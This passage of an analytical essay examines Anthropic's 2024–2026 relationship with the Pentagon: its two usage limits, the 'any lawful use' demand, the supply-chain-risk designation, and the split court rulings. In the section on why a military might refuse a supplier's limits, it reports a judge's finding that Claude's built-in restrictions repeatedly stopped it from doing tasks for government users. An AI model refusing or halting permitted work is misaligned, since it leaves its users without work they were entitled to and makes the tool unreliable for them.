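These were proposals that the government would have to adopt to restrain itself. Amodei also wrote that every member of his coalition must have similar safeguards. The US, the coalition's leading member, did not have them, so on a strict reading it would not have qualified.

The Decoder reported that critics of the January essay pointed to Palantir, which helps US immigration authorities track migrants inside the country. This doesn't show that Claude had any part in that work. But Amodei wrote at length about surveillance by democracies without explaining why Palantir was a suitable company to sell through.

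Anthropic's answer offers much less to people outside the US, because a government can respect its own citizens and still start an unjust war, which neither limit covers. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that operational decisions belong to the military and that Anthropic's limits concern only broad areas of use. A week earlier, he had said that the company had never objected to a particular operation. This position is reasonable, since few people would want an AI company to hold a veto over each airstrike, but it means Anthropic relies on the US government's judgment about whom to fight. Amodei doesn't seem to have said how far a democracy could decline before Anthropic would stop supplying it.

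### Whether money explains the conduct as well

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the story of a race with China benefits the companies that tell it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it warned about and was preparing to go public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion.

Anthropic's best evidence against this is the revenue it gave up. Amodei said in February 2026 that the company had forgone several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which is probably more than it could have earned from the Pentagon agreement. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said it was the only frontier developer that refused to serve companies majority-owned from places such as China, wherever they are based. A cynic could answer that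 the policy also makes it harder for Chinese competitors to copy Claude and earns goodwill in Washington.

The 2024 deal doesn't show whether Anthropic was acting on the argument in Amodei's essay or seeking sales, because either motive would have led it to sign. Its refusal in February 2026 is better evidence, since it put the Pentagon's business at risk. Even then, Anthropic may have valued its reputation with employees and other customers more than that business. Both motives were probably real, and Anthropic rarely had to choose between them until 2026.

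### The claim that others would have supplied the military anyway

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast". He was writing about building AI, but the same argument applies to selling it to the military. Other companies were certainly moving in that direction:

- **10 January 2024:** OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies, while keeping a ban on developing weapons.
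- **4 November 2024:** Meta opened its Llama models to US defense and national security agencies and their contractors.
- **4 December 2024:** OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, to improve defenses against drones.
- **4 February 2025:** Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.
- **June and July 2025:** The Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each, first with OpenAI and then with Anthropic, Google and xAI.

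OpenAI dropped its ban on military use five months before Anthropic announced its government exceptions, so Anthropic was not the first AI company to loosen its rules. Three days before the Palantir deal was announced, Meta said it was making its Llama models available to US defense agencies. Such deals take longer than three days to negotiate, so neither company is likely to have been copying the other's announcement.

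Anthropic's example could have influenced Google's and OpenAI's later moves, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Google's executives defended their change by saying that democracies should lead in AI development. This is very close to Amodei's argument, but many others in the industry were making it too. Anthropic's example might still have made the two companies' decisions easier to defend, because an executive facing angry employees could now say that even Anthropic worked with the military.

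The dates are weaker evidence about what the Pentagon would have had without Anthropic. It could have used another language model, since Llama was free to download and Palantir had already agreed to offer OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. But Amodei says Anthropic was the first frontier company on the government's classified networks, and Claude was reportedly still the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems in early 2026. If that is right, refusing to supply Claude would have left the military with a weaker tool for classified work, perhaps for more than a year.

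Anthropic therefore has trouble using all of its arguments at once. If other companies can easily replace Claude, refusing to supply it achieves little, but the Pentagon can also drop Anthropic over limits it dislikes. If Claude is hard to replace, Anthropic's limits have some influence, but refusing to supply it would also have an effect. Amodei also doesn't always treat the prospect of being replaced as a reason to supply what the Pentagon wants. In his February statement, he refused to drop the two limits and offered to help the Pentagon move smoothly to another provider, which might well permit what Anthropic would not.

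## What the 2026 break with the Pentagon showed

Critics of the 2024 deal thought Anthropic's limits were too weak, but in 2026 the Pentagon decided that a supplier shouldn't set such limits at all. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". Anthropic had already been resisting the same demand in private for months. It refused publicly in February, and by October the department said it had stopped using Claude.

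### Why a military might refuse a supplier's limits

The Pentagon argues partly that a company should not decide what the military may do. Congress and the courts already limit the armed forces, and voters choose the president who commands them. In its view, when Anthropic forbids something the law allows, an unelected company overrules that system on a question of war. Judge Gregory Katsas agreed in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the September ruling in which the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work. He wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks, as Stanciuc reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

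The other part is reliability. Officers have to know before an operation starts whether their tools will work, and an officer with minutes to act can't wait for a software company's permission. Katsas wrote that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. He feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said in a court declaration that its leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits.

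The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, made a similar case. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but objected to a "mission-critical AI vendor" taking the business and keeping control over lawful uses.

This argument is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to treat the supplier as a security threat. Nobody in the litigation denied that the Pentagon could switch suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move off Claude. The argument also confuses Anthropic's contract with Claude's training. If Anthropic had signed the "all lawful uses" term, a model trained to refuse certain requests would have kept refusing them until Anthropic trained a new one.

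The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, the two limits restrict the military very little in practice. The remaining disagreement is about borderline cases and legal surveillance that Amodei would still count as mass surveillance.

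### From negotiation to ban

Most of the facts are undisputed, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California laid them out in August. In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept the two limits. From early December until early March, Amodei and Michael traded emails and draft contract language.

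On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the "all lawful uses" term. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The designation would imply that Claude was too dangerous to use, even though invoking the Act would imply that the department needed it.

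Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience". At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their latest draft contract.

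The court record contains much less about the incident that supposedly damaged the relationship. The claims that US forces used Claude through Palantir in their January raid on Venezuela, and that Anthropic had to ask Palantir about it, come from press reports. In court, Michael said an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a remark to a software vendor questioning the use of Claude in an operation. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law, morality or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei had told the department before the ban that the company had no objection.

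The D.C. Circuit described what is apparently the same incident as a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an ongoing overseas operation. That description seems too strong, because Michael had written in his memorandum recommending the designation that the existing terms "clearly permitted" the use.

### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two laws at once, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Both laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier that poses a "supply chain risk", but Congress defined the risk differently in each.

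| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add a function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful (27 August) | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 (25 September) |

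Judge Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in § 3252. The Pentagon's own instructions from 2012 describe the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". By the time of her ruling, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could sabotage Claude during an operation, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

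The appeals court applied a broader definition. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read "manipulate" a product as operating or controlling it skillfully, and "deny" its use as declining to allow it. Neither required bad intent, since what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why".

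Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. She thought Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who work by deception, not at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She argued that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable becomes a supply chain risk. (Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she argued that Anthropic did fit the definition, but this is almost certainly a dropped "not".) Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

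Henderson's reading seems better, because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list of things that spies and saboteurs do, and a published contract term would be an odd addition to that list. The majority's reading does have some support in the text, since Congress wrote "any person" and attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs.

The courts also disagreed about free speech, so the wording of the statutes can't fully explain their different rulings. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government harmed it, and that the speech caused the harm. The appeals court accepted the first two. On the third, Katsas pointed to the timeline, which Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces. Anthropic had advocated AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a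 contract. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay warned about military AI, and acted against Anthropic only when he rejected the contract term.

Lin thought the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance". She noted that officials had threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, and had kept negotiating with the company after calling it a threat. She also had Michael's memorandum, in which he wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

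Katsas is probably right that the refusal started the dispute. It's harder to believe that speech played no part, because the Pentagon's own memorandum lists press statements among its reasons. The refusal also doesn't explain why a company that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude for its payroll. Hegseth's post demanded that, although according to Mondaq, the Justice Department later told Lin's court that contractors could use Claude for other work. The appeals court was reviewing only the exclusion under § 4713, while Lin was also reviewing Trump's order and the contractor boycott, which look much more like punishment.

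The judges also differed on how much to trust the executive. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the exclusion while it heard the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description applies equally to whatever replaced Claude. Henderson said at the same hearing that she saw no evidence of malice on Anthropic's part and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

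Fifteen outside briefs in the case supported Anthropic, and only Thayer's supported the government. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed one of the fifteen, and former defense secretary Leon Panetta and the Institute for Security and Technology filed another. The officers were objecting to the designation, though, and may have disliked Anthropic's limits as much as Hegseth did.

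Both rulings can stand together. Lin's ruling blocked the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott, and was still in effect in late September. The exclusion under the other law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of work that contractors do for it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. The full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

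### How Claude left the Pentagon

Several civilian agencies cut off Claude within days of Trump's order, but the Pentagon took much longer. On 5 March its chief information officer gave all parts of the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. In the meantime, during a war, Anthropic had to keep supplying a model that the department had formally declared a national security risk.

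Anthropic's lawyers called this a contradiction. It partly is, since nobody would leave a suspected saboteur in place for six months. But it also helps the Pentagon's case, because it shows how much the department had depended on one supplier. In early October the department said it had stopped using Claude, and Palantir has said it replaced the model.

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break. It had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" with the department. Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff, though he had reason to be critical of a rival that had just taken his customer. Hegseth's January order requires any new contract for AI services to include the "any lawful use" clause, so the models that replace Claude will probably have fewer contractual limits than Claude did, whatever safeguards their makers build into them.

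Other parts of the government stayed interested in Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model it was deploying for defensive cybersecurity, and gave government partners access. Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials on 17 April. Around the same time, according to press reports cited by Judge Lin, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. If those reports were right, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was adopting Anthropic's newest model while the rest of the department was removing the company's older ones. The government gave Lin no evidence to explain why it would work this closely with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

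### Whether the limits held under pressure

Anthropic kept the two limits both when Hegseth threatened its business and when he carried out the threat. It says the designation has cost it billions of dollars. But critics who expected the terms to loosen can point out that Anthropic had offered to give up most of its other restrictions before the ultimatum.

Anthropic may also have held the two limits less firmly in private than in public. If Michael's account of the December meeting is accurate, Anthropic was willing to consider exceptions case by case. He gave that account while defending the designation, but he seems unlikely to have invented it, because it makes Anthropic look more flexible. The draft contract of early March raises a similar doubt, since either Anthropic or the Pentagon had moved far enough for Michael to think a deal was close.

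Anthropic's usage limits restricted the Pentagon only while it wanted Claude. Once it was willing to switch, they had no effect on what it could do with another company's model.

### Whether anyone could verify compliance

No court found that the military had broken Anthropic's terms, but this is weaker evidence of compliance than it seems, because Anthropic could not see the military's prompts.

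The executive's question about the operation is the only publicly known attempt by someone at Anthropic to learn how the military was using Claude. The question went through a vendor, and Michael later cited it as something that had made Anthropic a greater risk. It became evidence in a national security case. A company that can't watch its product being used has to ask such questions, and other suppliers will have noticed how this one was treated.

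A supplier could not easily check for forbidden uses itself without becoming more of a security risk. A monitoring system good enough to catch them would give a private company a view of classified operations, and the Pentagon would have had much better grounds for calling that a risk.

### Whether taking part changed what the military may do

The written ban on the two uses ended when the Pentagon stopped using Claude. Parnell's assurance that the department wants neither use is a statement of policy, which a later spokesman could quickly reverse.

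Anthropic's involvement may even have left the military with fewer restrictions. Hegseth's order applies to every AI supplier, and he issued it while Anthropic was refusing to accept the same clause. He might well have issued it anyway, given his views on "Responsible AI". The appeals court's ruling is more clearly a result of the dispute. CCIA warns that the government can now use a law against foreign espionage to pressure any vendor over its contract terms. Trade groups tend to expect the worst from rulings like this, but Henderson, who has no product to sell, interpreted it similarly.

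On the other hand, Anthropic got the two limits in its contract debated in public and in court, which it could not have done without being a supplier. If it had turned the Pentagon down in 2024, few people would have heard of them. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, though they signed it in their personal capacities.
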